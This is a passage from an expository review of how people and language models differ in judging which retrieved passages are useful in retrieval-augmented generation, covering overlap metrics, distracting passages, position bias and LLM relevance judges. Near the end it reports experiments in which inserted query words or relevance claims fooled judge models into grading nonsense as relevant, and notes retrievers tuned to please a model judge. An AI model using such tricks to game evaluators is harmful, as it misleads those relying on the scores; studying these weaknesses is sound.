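Still, 13% and 55% aren't directly comparable, because two models can reach an overlap of 100%, while a model and an editor can reach at most 50%. One way to put them on the same scale is to divide the gain over chance by the largest possible gain. This gives 48% for two models. For people and models, it gives 8% if the marked passage is always among the ten, 16% if it's there for 80% of queries, and 29% if it's there for 60%. In all three cases the models agree more with each other than with people, but in the last case the difference is much smaller than the original percentages suggest.

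The models may also agree because they all attend to readable text, whether or not it helps. All the models in this comparison came from one family. In *LLM-Specific Utility*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues compared models by measured utility instead of attention and also found more overlap within a family than between families. So we shouldn't take 55% as typical for any two language models.

### How the number of selected passages changes the result

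The annotation experiment by Zhang, Tang and colleagues avoids the problem of missing passages. For each MS MARCO query, they combined the human-marked passage with hard negatives from a keyword retriever and a dense retriever, then shuffled the list. The model could always select the marked passage, and every stage of annotation started from the same pool.

They reported the number of passages selected, precision, and recall at each stage. The last two columns below follow from those figures. The highest possible overlap is the overlap the model would have if it always selected the marked passage and still selected the same number of passages on average.

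| Model and stage | Passages selected | Precision | Recall | Overlap | Highest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B, relevant | 6.2 | 15.1% | 92.8% | 15% | 16% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, useful | 2.9 | 29.5% | 84.8% | 28% | 34% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, top 10% by usefulness | 1.0 | 71.3% | 72.0% | 56% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, relevant | 13.8 | 7.1% | 97.6% | 7% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, useful | 7.7 | 11.9% | 91.6% | 12% | 13% |
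| Llama-3.1-8B, top 10% by usefulness | 1.2 | 36.5% | 41.0% | 24% | 83% |

With the same queries and human labels, Qwen's overlap rises from 15% at the first stage to 56% at the last, even though the share of marked passages it leaves out also rises, from 7% to 28%. The overlap goes up because Qwen drops other passages much faster. In the extreme case, Llama's first stage, the model selects the marked passage almost every time but also selects about thirteen others, so the overlap is only 7%.

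The size of the selection matters because selecting more passages lowers the highest possible overlap but doesn't change the overlap expected by chance. Suppose the pool has $n$ passages, one of them marked, and the model picks $k$ at random. It includes the marked passage with probability $k/n$, and when it does, the overlap is $1/k$. The average overlap is therefore $1/n$, whatever the value of $k$. The highest possible overlap is $1/k$, so with a large selection, even perfect recall produces an overlap close to chance.

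Overlap is a poor way to compare models that decide how many passages to select. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) reports that some models accept too many documents as relevant, while larger and newer ones accept too few. A difference in overlap between two models may therefore reflect how many passages each selects rather than how well it identifies the ones people find useful.

The most informative rows are those where the model selects about one passage, since the editor usually marked one too. Qwen's selection included the editor's for 72% of queries, and Llama's for 41%, even though Llama selected slightly more passages. These results suggest that there is no single typical level of agreement between people and language models. Qwen also did far better than Flan-T5 probably did in AAR, but Qwen had over a hundred times as many parameters, it stated its choices while Flan-T5's were inferred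 from attention, and the pools were different.

Some of Qwen's other choices may be correct, since some of the hard negatives probably answer the question just as well. Zhang, Tang and colleagues read the low precision at the relevance stage as a sign of many false positives. They are probably partly right, but we can't tell from precision alone how many of the extra passages are bad.

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it also depends on which passages are in the pool. When Flan-T5 picks two passages out of ten and includes the marked one for 26% of queries, kappa is 0.05. Adding 90 passages on unrelated topics that neither side would choose raises kappa to 0.16 without changing either selection, because the two sides now agree on rejecting 90 more passages.

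### How many human-marked passages help a given model

Zhang, Bi and colleagues measured how useful passages were to the models reading them, which is closer to what a RAG developer wants to know. They added the human-marked passages to the top 20 retrieved ones and calculated each passage's utility for each of four reading models. They report that only about half of the human-marked passages were useful to a given model on Natural Questions and the factual part of MS MARCO.

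This is a recall figure, so it can't be compared directly with AAR's 13%, which counts the model's extra choices as disagreement. "About half" also fits MS MARCO better than Natural Questions. MS MARCO has 1.1 marked passages per question, and their passage counts put the useful share at 41–48%, depending on the model. Natural Questions has about three per question, and the useful share is only 22–27%. There, "about half" is closer to the share of questions with at least one useful marked passage.

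That share can be estimated from the models' accuracy. Qwen3-8B answered 17.5% of the MS MARCO questions correctly without any passages, and 67.4% when it got only the human-marked passages that were useful to it. The difference suggests that about 50% of questions had a useful marked passage. This assumes that the model answered unaided when no marked passage was useful, and that useful passages didn't interfere with one another when there were several. The same subtraction gives these ranges for the four models:

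| Dataset | Questions answered without passages | Questions with a useful marked passage | The same, among questions not answered without passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, factual part | 17–21% | 44–51% | 54–64% |
| Natural Questions | 25–36% | 41–49% | 64–68% |
| TriviaQA | 59–76% | 18–32% | 75–80% |

Much of the gap comes from the definition of measured utility, under which no marked passage can count as useful for a question the model already answers correctly. Such questions make up about 90% of the questions with no useful marked passage on TriviaQA, 49–62% on Natural Questions, and 34–42% on MS MARCO.

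The raw figure can overstate how much people and models disagree. TriviaQA has the lowest share of questions with a useful marked passage because the models could already answer most of its questions without one. Among the questions they couldn't answer alone, marked passages helped more often on TriviaQA than on any other dataset.

On MS MARCO, the definition explains less. Even among questions that the models got wrong unaided, 36–46% had no marked passage that fixed the answer. Some of these passages may be hard for the models to use, and others may have led to correct answers that the string matching missed.

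A different definition of utility would give a different result. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2025) bases a passage's score on the probability that a model given the passage will answer rather than abstain, and makes the score negative if the passage isn't relevant. Like Salemi and Zamani's method, it gives credit for passages that the model didn't need. But a passage can only get a positive score if a person or a judge model has labelled it relevant. If the labels come from people, this requirement guarantees part of the agreement between utility and human labels.

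A low overlap does not necessarily mean a large loss in accuracy. With all the human-marked passages, Qwen3-8B answered 64.9% of the MS MARCO questions correctly. About half of those passages had no measured utility for the model, but removing them raised accuracy only to 67.4%. Adding useful passages from the top 20 raised it to 71.2%. The same two steps had a larger effect on Natural Questions, raising accuracy from 67.3% to 74.0% and then to 78.6%. These gains are upper limits, because finding the useful passages this way requires the correct answers.

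Zhang, Bi and colleagues read the passages that models had marked as useful but people hadn't, and found that most did help answer the question. They suggest that the original annotators may never have seen these passages. In those cases, the low overlap comes from gaps in the human labels, and people and models may not differ in what they find useful.

### A fairer comparison

Someone who wants to know how far people and a particular model agree can avoid most of these problems with a small study of their own:

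1. Give both sides the same candidates. If human labels already exist, add the marked passages to the retrieved ones and shuffle them, so that their position doesn't give them away. It's better still to have people judge every passage in the pool, because an unmarked passage is then one that somebody actually rejected.

2. Make the selections the same size. If people marked one passage for a query, take the model's top choice, and if they marked three, take its top three. Overlap can then reach 100%. With one choice each, precision, recall and overlap are all the same number for a single query: 100% or 0. Measured utility often leaves several passages tied at 1, so it needs a rule for breaking ties, such as the likelihood of the correct answer. Questions that the model answers without any passages should go in a separate group.

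3. Calculate what chance would give. With one choice each from 20 passages, random picking produces a match for 5% of queries. The retriever's own top result is a useful second baseline, because a model that merely repeats the retriever's order may match people fairly often. The sample also has to be large enough. In the AAR example, 26% has a margin of error of about 6 points with 200 queries, which just reaches the 20% expected by chance. With 1,000 queries, the margin is under 3 points.

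4. Have a second group of people label the same pool, or at least a sample of it. People don't fully agree with one another either. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) lists three earlier studies in which the overlap between human assessors was 30%, 36% and 49%. Those figures come from other collections, so they can't serve as the baseline for a new one. But if two people make the same choice for 60% of queries and the model matches each of them for 55%, the model differs from people only slightly more than they differ from each other. If it matches them for 20%, there is a real difference to explain.

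## Why a document that helps a person may not help a model

Even a fair comparison may show that people mark one passage as useful while a reading model answers better with another. Missing labels and poor model judgement explain some of these cases. In the rest, the person and the model benefit from different text, and the remedy depends on the reason. For example, the model may need no passage because it can already answer the question, or it may misread the passage and only need a plainer one.

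### Questions the model can already answer

Zhang, Bi and colleagues divide questions into known ones, which a model answers correctly without any passage, and unknown ones, which it doesn't. Adding a passage can't raise accuracy on known questions, but it can lower accuracy. Even human-marked passages sometimes lowered it slightly.

The harm is easier to see when the model reads 20 retrieved passages. Zhang, Bi and colleagues report accuracy separately for known and unknown questions. Combining these accuracies with the share of each kind of question shows how many correct answers a model gained and lost. All numbers in the table are percentages of the whole dataset.

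| Dataset and model | Correct without passages | Gained with passages | Lost with passages | Correct with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 36.2 | 27.2 | 5.3 | 58.1 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B | 24.7 | 37.1 | 3.4 | 58.4 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5 | 17.1 | 4.4 | 88.3 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B | 59.2 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 87.6 |
| MS MARCO, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.1 | 25.2 | 3.9 | 40.5 |
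| MS MARCO, Qwen3-8B | 17.5 | 28.7 | 3.4 | 42.8 |

When given documents, Llama-3.1-8B got about one in seven of the Natural Questions it had answered correctly without them wrong. These losses are not visible in its overall accuracy, which rose because the model gained five times as many correct answers as it lost.

Some of these losses have causes other than the passages' content. The model probably only just got some of the known questions right, so almost any change to the prompt could have led it to a wrong answer. A developer can check this by adding an unrelated passage of similar length. If the model loses as many correct answers with that passage as with the marked one, the marked passage's content isn't the cause.

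Sometimes a document clearly fails to help a model because of its content. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026) give an example in *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Asked "Who won the most MVP awards in the NBA?", a model correctly answered "Kareem Abdul-Jabbar" on its own, but not after reading a passage labelled as relevant. The passage starts mid-sentence, with "the award a record six times", and never names the player. A person reading the whole article would know who the player was, but the model had only the fragment.

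### Passages that are hard for the model to process

The NBA passage was also hard for the model to predict. The usual measure of this is perplexity, which for a text of $T$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big)$$

where $p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$ is the probability the model gives to token $w_t$ after reading the tokens before it. A model that gives every token a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10 on that text, and a model that predicts every token with certainty has a perplexity of 1.

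Zhang, Bi and colleagues found that the human-marked passages that were useful to a model had lower perplexity for that model than those that weren't, most clearly on Natural Questions. Larger Qwen3 models had lower perplexity on the marked passages. They also made better use of them on unknown questions, even though the questions a stronger model can't answer alone are probably harder.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues suggest that a passage is more likely to help a model if it is easy for the model to read. This is plausible, but they show only a correlation. In the NBA example, the missing name raises the perplexity and removes the answer, so smoother prose wouldn't help unless it restored the name. Passages about familiar facts are also probably easy to predict, but they can't be useful if the model can already answer the question without them. Comparing passages only on questions the model can't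 answer unaided would be cleaner.

Perplexity can be a useful warning sign even if it isn't a cause. Tian and colleagues used it with relevance estimates and readability measures to predict how much retrieved passages would improve an answer, and their predictions were most accurate when they combined several kinds of signal. Relevance estimates alone were weak predictors, and the best of the five they tried had a rank correlation of only about 0.20 with the actual improvement.

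A developer can test whether wording is the cause by rewording a passage without changing its facts. In the invented cruise example, the model misread a clause from a ticket contract. The developer could rewrite that clause in plain English, rewrite the plain passage about who pays in legal language, and have a person confirm that the facts are unchanged. If accuracy rises after the first edit and falls after the second, wording matters. Both edits should keep the phrase "the passenger" in roughly the same place, because moving it may make the answer easier to spot.

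### Useful content that doesn't state the answer

In the cruise example, Yu and colleagues thought the model benefited from another angle on the question. Their second example is the query "what is annexation?" The human-marked passage begins by defining annexation generally, as the joining of two things, usually a lesser one to a larger. The passage Flan-T5 gave the most attention describes one state forcibly taking another's territory, which is generally held to be illegal. Yu and colleagues observe that human-marked passages put the answer at the beginning, while the model's choices may lack the exact answer but can explain something more specifically.

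Yu and colleagues deleted the exact reference answer wherever it appeared in the retrieved documents. The model's performance dropped more with a retriever trained on human labels than with one trained on the model's choices. Only 0.6% of the model-preferred documents contained the exact answer, compared with 13.0% of the human-preferred ones. They conclude that the model-preferred documents help in ways other than supplying the exact answer.

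The test is weaker than it looks. If the retrieved documents contained exact answers in similar proportions, the deletion changed only 0.6% of the model-preferred documents and 13.0% of the others. We would then expect a smaller drop for the model-preferred documents even if they were useless. The gap between these percentages also comes partly from how the dataset was built. MS MARCO's editors wrote the reference answers from the passages they marked, and a passage that gives the same answer in other words counts as not containing it.

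Flan-T5's attention may also have selected passages that were readable rather than helpful, such as the encyclopedia-style one on annexation. Training on these selections improved later answers, but that doesn't show that the passages helped by offering a different angle.

Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2025), in *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?*, give another reason to doubt that passages people judge relevant will help a model. They measured how much retrieved passages improved Llama-3-8B's answers to 97 queries for which human assessors had judged many passages. Human-judged relevance had only a small positive correlation with improvement, and the correlation shrank as they added passages. Some highly relevant sets of passages helped little, but they found no evidence that sets with low relevance could help a lot. On the 43 queries from 2019, answers scored 15%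 higher with up to 15 relevant passages than with no passages, but only 0.1% higher with 15 non-relevant ones.

However, their scoring favours the human labels, because an answer scores well if it resembles a passage that people judged relevant. An answer that took an unusual but useful angle could score lower.

A more direct test would give the model, one at a time, model-preferred passages that don't contain the answer in any wording. It would compare the model's accuracy with each passage to its accuracy with no passage and with an equally readable passage on another topic. If only the model-preferred passage raises accuracy, its content is helping.

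### Distracting passages

A person can skip an irrelevant search result, but in RAG the model reads everything in its prompt. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure how likely a passage is to mislead a model. They ask the model to answer question $q$ from an irrelevant passage $p$, or to output NO-RESPONSE if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that it fails to abstain:

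$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p)=1-p^{\mathrm{LLM}}(\text{NO-RESPONSE}\mid q,p)$$

A passage is a weak distractor if this is below 0.2 and a hard distractor if it is above 0.8.

In one of their examples, the question is which film has the song "On the Road Again". The relevant passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*. A language model wrote the distracting passage, which says that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Given both passages, Falcon-3-3B answered "Smokey and the Bandit II". A careful human reader would probably not make this mistake, because the distracting passage says the belief is wrong.

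On Natural Questions, adding one hard distractor to the human-marked passage lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points across models. Llama-3.3-70B dropped from 81.1% to 75.2% with a hard distractor, but only to 80.1% with a weak one. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* reports a similar experiment in which models read one relevant passage and four distractors. Replacing weak distractors with hard ones lowered accuracy by 5.1 to 9.1 points. Traditional retrieval metrics score the two sets equally because they treat every irrelevant passage as useless rather than harmful.

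The distracting effect can be high even when a passage hasn't misled the model, because the model may ignore the instruction to abstain and answer from memory. Amiraz and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing passages for the same question, but applying the fixed thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8 does not. The drop in accuracy is therefore stronger evidence of harm than the score.

Better retrieval doesn't remove the problem. Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages near the top of the results were more distracting than those lower down, and that reranking the results with a second model made the irrelevant passages at the top even more distracting. They suggest that irrelevant passages the retriever mistakenly ranks highly can also mislead the reading model. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) report in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* that more than 60% of queries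 had at least one highly distracting passage in the top ten.

A small share of hard distractors can greatly reduce a model's accuracy on a long prompt. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions with different mixtures of hard and easy distractors. In prompts of 128,000 tokens, accuracy was 87.0% with no hard distractors, 72.5% when they made up 10% of the distractors, and 62.5% when they made up 80%. The first 10% caused more than half of the drop.

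But if the passages are of similar length, 10% of such a long prompt is about as much text as 80% of a 16,000-token prompt. Hard distractors cut accuracy by 12 points in that shorter prompt, from 90.0% to 78.0%, compared with 14.5 points in the longer one. Much of the damage may therefore depend on the number of hard distractors rather than their share of the prompt.

To test whether distraction explains a disagreement, a developer can first give the model only the passage that people marked as useful. If that passage helps alone but not in the full list, the developer can then replace the other passages one at a time with unrelated text of the same length. Accuracy should recover when the distracting passage is replaced.

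### Position in the list and in the passage

People usually read search results from the top and stop when they have found enough, so metrics such as NDCG give less credit to passages lower down. This habit may also affect the labels. MS MARCO's editors saw the passages in ranked order, so they may have left a good passage near the bottom unmarked because they already had what they needed.

Language models have different position biases from people. In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Qwen-2.5-7B answered 500 questions with one relevant passage placed at different positions in a list of irrelevant ones. Accuracy was highest when the passage was near the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) found this pattern mostly in shorter prompts. In longer ones, accuracy fell when the relevant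 text came early.

Position seems to matter much less with ordinary retrieval results. Cuconasu and colleagues found only a marginal effect, because a position that makes a model more likely to use a relevant passage also makes it more likely to use a distracting one. Arranging passages according to which positions a model uses most worked no better than shuffling them.

The full order can still matter. Tian and colleagues reversed lists of 15 passages from a retrieval system with a strong reranker, using 6,980 MS MARCO queries. The improvement over answering without passages fell from 9.2% to 6.1%. This may be consistent with the results of Cuconasu and colleagues, because they compared reordering with random shuffling, while a full reversal puts the least promising passages first.

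A retriever can also learn to favor passages with the answer in a particular position. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) trained retrievers on passages with answers at the beginning, middle or end. Each performed best on the position it had seen in training, and balanced training data nearly removed the bias. If human-marked passages tend to open with the answer, as Yu and colleagues observed, a retriever trained on them may undervalue passages that give the answer later, even though the reading model might have used those passages without difficulty.

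A developer can test the two position effects separately. To test the effect of position in the list, the developer keeps the same passages and moves only the useful one. To test the effect of position within a passage, the developer moves the sentence with the answer and checks that the text still makes sense. The list test is worth repeating with real retrieved passages, because a carefully constructed list can exaggerate the effect.

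### Evidence that sways a model

When sources disagree, people often look for signs of credibility. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied which signs affect models. They wrote contentious yes-or-no questions with GPT-4, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and collected web passages supporting each answer. A model then read one passage from each side and answered the question. A passage's win rate is the share of these contests in which the model gave the answer the passage supports. For a passage $p_{\text{yes}}$ that supports "yes", this is

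$$\mathrm{WR}(p_{\text{yes}},q)=\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\mathcal{P}_{q,\text{no}}}\big[\mathbb{1}[f(p_{\text{yes}},p,q)=\text{yes}]\big]$$

where $\mathcal{P}_{q,\text{no}}$ is the set of opposing passages and $f$ is the model's answer. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the answer is "yes" and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over the opposing passages. Each pair appeared in both orders, and each passage faced at least five opponents.

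Similarity between the passage and the question was strongly correlated with win rate for every model except GPT-4. Readability scores were not, and perplexity had at most a small effect. Wan and colleagues then edited the passages, which gives better evidence of cause. Adding a sentence at the start saying that the text was about the question raised a passage's win rate substantially. Adding scientific references or a more objective tone had little effect or lowered it. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end, to separate the effect of an edit's content from the effect of changing the text at all.

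More recent models do respond to some signs of credibility. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models conflicting facts from different sources. All the models preferred facts with a named source to facts without one, and most preferred institutions, such as governments and newspapers, to individuals. The difference from Wan and colleagues' results may reflect progress in the models, but the experiments also tested different things. Wan and colleagues added references within the text and left out web addresses and publication dates, while the later study varied the source itself.

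A passage that sways a model doesn't necessarily help it. Win rate measures how often the model adopts a passage's position, whether or not that position is true. Suppose a page claims that lemons cure cancer, and someone adds a sentence at the top stating that the page is about whether lemons cure cancer. If the sentence makes the model more likely to repeat the claim, the page's win rate goes up and the model's accuracy goes down. The same sentence on a page that correctly rejects the claim could raise both win rate and accuracy.

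To test whether an edit makes passages more useful or only more persuasive, a developer needs questions with known answers, along with passages that support the right answers and passages that support wrong ones. The developer then makes the same edit to both kinds of passage. If the model follows true and false passages more often by the same amount, the edit has made them more persuasive without helping the model tell which is right. If the increase is larger for true passages, the edited feature is a better candidate for a usefulness signal.

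Asking a model which passage it finds convincing doesn't reliably show which passage will influence its answer. Wan and colleagues had models rate individual passages from 1 to 5, and the ratings had little correlation with the passages' win rates.

### What has changed in newer models

Newer models are better at handling text that is merely irrelevant. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested models on logic problems with up to 128 irrelevant rules. Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 27B solved every problem even with 128, while the older Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell to 90% with only 32. Neither being newer nor being trained to reason guarantees this improvement, though. Accuracy for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% with 64 irrelevant rules.

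Misleading text remains a problem. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added either a random document or a distractor that a language model had written for the question. These are results from two sets of questions that require facts from several documents:

| Model | Questions | No distractor | Random document | Written distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MultihopRAG | 84.0% | 81.0% | 33.0% |
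| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MuSiQue | 87.3% | 85.0% | 37.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | MultihopRAG | 77.0% | 74.0% | 72.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | MuSiQue | 85.0% | 74.0% | 64.3% |

The written distractors were probably a harder test than most retrieved text, and their effect varied widely. On a third set, SealQA, they lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by less than two points and gpt-oss-120b's by almost 23. Lee and colleagues also found that, with distractors present, accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer. They think the distractors misdirected the reasoning, though harder questions may also have prompted longer reasoning.

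Training can make a model more resistant to distracting passages. Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 800 questions with highly distracting passages. On Natural Questions cases where no passage contained the answer, its accuracy rose from 12.8% to 32.0%. Training with ordinary retrieved passages raised it only to 21.0%.

Judging by the results for Qwen3, difficulty with wording also seems to matter less for stronger models, while prior knowledge matters more. On Natural Questions, Qwen3-32B's unaided accuracy was about ten points higher than Qwen3-8B's. As models learn more, human-marked passages will more often contain information they already know. Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b date from 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026, so distractors may harm a system built today less than they harmed these two.

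## Model judges as stand-ins for human assessors

A judge model that replaces a human assessor has to predict which documents people would find useful. When its label differs from the assessor's, either may be wrong, or the query may allow both labels.

### UMBRELA and the TREC 2024 comparison

Much of the evidence comes from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. Research teams get the same queries and collection and submit runs, each containing one retriever's ranked results for all the queries. NIST's assessors then grade the passages ranked near the top of those runs. In TREC's Deep Learning track, which uses MS MARCO passages, they grade on a scale from 0 to 3. A 0 means the passage has nothing to do with the query, and a 1 means it seems related but doesn't answer the query. A 2 means it has some answer, perhaps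 an unclear or buried one, and a 3 means it is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer.

Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) automated this grading in *UMBRELA*, using a prompt that reproduces one Microsoft researchers had developed for Bing. The judge, GPT-4o, gets one query, one passage and the four definitions. It is told to consider the intent behind the search, measure how well the passage matches a likely intent and how trustworthy the passage is, and then give a single number without any reasoning.

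The prompt also defines the grades a second time, by topic. A 1 is for a passage "somewhat related to the topic" and a 3 is for one that "only and entirely refers to the topic". The two definitions can conflict. A passage that is entirely about people missing cruise ships, but doesn't say what to do about it, deserves a 1 under the first and arguably a 3 under the second.

In 2024, the organisers of TREC's track on RAG compared four ways of producing labels. One was NIST's usual manual process, and the other three used UMBRELA to different extents. The comparison covered 77 runs from 19 teams. The usual measure of how similarly two sets of labels rank such runs is Kendall's tau:

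$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs, $C$ is the number of pairs of runs that both sets of labels put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) reports a tau of 0.89 for UMBRELA on the 2024 runs. With 77 runs there are 2,926 pairs, so the human labels and UMBRELA put about 160 pairs in opposite orders.

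Arabzadeh and Clarke cite an older TREC experiment in which two independent sets of human labels had a tau of 0.896, and they suggest 0.9 as a minimum for replacing human labels. The organisers of a TREC track argued that automatic labels could replace manual ones. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (Mohtadi and Demartini, 2026) recounts that other researchers soon disputed this because developers could tune their retrievers to score well with the model judge. By 2025 the track had a separate task for producing labels. One entry listed in NIST's *TREC 2025 Proceedings* (2025) took a majority vote over several versions of UMBRELA. Voting removes mistakes that only one version makes, but mistakes the versions share remain.

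### Ranking retrievers well while misjudging documents

A judge can have a high tau and still grade individual documents differently from people. In an invented example, three retrievers return ten documents each, with no overlap. The table shows how many of each retriever's ten documents are marked relevant by people and by each of two judges.

| Retriever | People | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
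| A | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 10 |

Suppose both judges reject four documents that people accepted and accept eight that people rejected. Each agrees with people on 18 of the 30 documents, for a kappa of only 0.2. Judge 1 spreads its mistakes over all three retrievers and still ranks them A, B, C, as people do, so its tau is 1. Judge 2 makes all four of its wrong rejections on A's documents and seven of its eight wrong acceptances on C's, so it ranks the retrievers C, B, A, and its tau is −1.

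Real judges mostly resemble Judge 1. Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?*, ran the UMBRELA prompt with four other models. These are the results for the 2023 Deep Learning track:

| Judge model | Kappa on the four grades | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.26 | 0.93 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.06 | 0.87 |

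FLAN-T5-large, with under a billion parameters, ranks the runs almost as well as GPT-4o, even though its judgments of individual passages barely agree with people's. The GPT-4o figures come from the original UMBRELA test on 82 queries and the others from 25 queries, so small differences mean little. On the 2020 runs, FLAN-T5-large's tau was only 0.72, which suggests that its good rankings were partly luck.

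A model judge can make many random mistakes and still show which retriever is better. But tau is not a reliable way to choose a judge for labeling training data, because a retriever learns from individual documents. Farzi and Dietz recommend only the larger judges for producing training labels.

The model's kappa also looks better when compared with the kappa between people. When Upadhyay and colleagues merged the four grades into relevant and not relevant, GPT-4o's kappa ranged from 0.42 to 0.50 across the years 2019 to 2023. The two sets of human labels in the older TREC experiment had a kappa of 0.52. Those labels were for a different collection, but the comparison suggests that much of the disagreement would remain if a second person replaced the model.

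### Leniency

Judge models often give higher grades than people. Arabzadeh and Clarke report that on the Deep Learning tracks of 2019 to 2021, the judge model UMBRELA marked 14,961 passages as non-relevant, compared with 17,376 for people. It marked 3,063 as perfectly relevant, compared with 2,429 for people.

Two of these numbers look wrong. The human counts that Upadhyay and colleagues published for the three years add up to 17,276 non-relevant passages, not 17,376, but the difference is small and hardly matters. The 3,063 figure is more worrying. It is also the number of passages that people graded "related" in 2021, so it may be a copying mistake. The non-relevant counts are safer evidence. Of about 31,500 passages, people gave the lowest grade to 55% and UMBRELA gave it to 48%.

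The effect of this leniency depends on which grades change. NIST's *TREC 2019* page explains that a "related" passage (grade 1) counts as not relevant in yes-or-no measures, because the passage doesn't answer the question. A judge that gives 1s to many passages people graded 0 is therefore lenient on the four-grade scale, but it may count no more passages as relevant than people do.

In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2024), Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues had nine models grade 4,222 passages from the 2021 and 2022 tracks. They counted only grades 2 and 3 as relevant. People had marked 33% of the passages as relevant. The table shows results for four of the models with a simple prompt. The last column follows approximately from the other two.

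| Judge model | Passages marked relevant | Of these, also relevant to people | Share of people's relevant passages found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R+ | 84% | 39% | 99% |
| LLaMA3 70B | 63% | 49% | 93% |
| GPT-4 | 53% | 56% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 69% | 67% |

Command-R+ accepts nearly every passage, so its acceptances carry little information, but people almost always agree with its rare rejections. GPT-4o accepts about as many passages as people do but misses a third of the ones they chose. With a longer prompt about writing a report, GPT-4o accepted 41%. Leniency therefore varies, and a developer has to measure it for the model, prompt and cutoff in use.

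Newer models still mark fewer documents as irrelevant than people do. In *NORMASTCU*, Fernandes, de Castro and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 812 pairs of queries and legal documents from Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts. Four human experts each marked as irrelevant between 57% and 67% of the documents they assessed. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, released in 2025, marked only 26–27% as irrelevant, and the other two models also marked a smaller share than any of the experts.

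Fernandes and colleagues then used the models' labels to rank 15 retrievers. Rankings by NDCG@10 were often very close to those from human labels, but rankings by the share of the top ten results that are relevant were less reliable. That share gives a wrongly accepted document the same weight in tenth place as in first, which may be why the models' leniency distorts it more. Eight of the 15 retrievers were variants of the same keyword method, so the rankings are less varied evidence than 15 distinct methods would have provided.

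Asking which of two passages is better avoids the need to set a threshold. Arabzadeh and Clarke tried this with GPT-4o, showing each pair in both orders and recording a tie if the answers conflicted. On pairs in which people had given one passage the highest grade for that query and the other a 0, the pairwise method preferred the same passage as people 91% of the time, compared with 79% for UMBRELA. Some of UMBRELA's shortfall comes from ties, since it has only four grades. But the pairwise method was worse at ranking the 2021 runs, with a tau of 0.82 against UMBRELA's 0.89, so the best method for comparing documents isn't necessarily the best for ranking retrievers.

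### Query words in irrelevant text

Alaofi and colleagues read passages that models had accepted and people had rejected, and noticed that many repeated the words of the query without answering it. Passages that GPT-4o wrongly accepted contained 81% of the query's words on average, compared with 74% for those it rightly accepted and 71% for those it rightly rejected.

Alaofi and colleagues tested whether the query's words caused the mistakes by inserting the query at a random point in nonsense passages, each made of 100 words drawn at random from a large collection of English text. The correct grade for these passages is always 0, but with the simple prompt, GPT-4 marked about 26% of them as perfectly relevant. It made fewer such mistakes with the two more detailed prompts, and when the query's words were scattered through the passage.

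They also inserted queries into real passages that both the person and the model had rejected. Here the models made more mistakes, but usually smaller ones. GPT-4 mostly raised the grade to 1, which wouldn't change a yes-or-no label. In a third test, they began the passage with a sentence saying it was dedicated to the query and contained the exact answer. This had no effect on most of the large models' grades when the rest of the passage was nonsense.

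GPT-4o resisted these tricks much better than GPT-4, particularly in the nonsense passages, and today's strongest models are far more capable than either. The experiment still shows that kappa isn't a sufficient check, because the simple prompt agreed well with people but was the easiest to fool. Many irrelevant passages rank highly because they share words with the query, so these wrong acceptances also tend to fall on the documents a retriever is most likely to return.

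### Source bias

Source bias is a retriever's or judge's preference for text written by a language model over equally good text written by a person. One possible cause is fluency, since model-written text tends to be smooth and to state its topic early. With a judge that has this bias, a retriever that returns mostly model-written pages would be in the same position as C under Judge 2 in the invented example, because the judge's wrong acceptances would be concentrated in that retriever's results.

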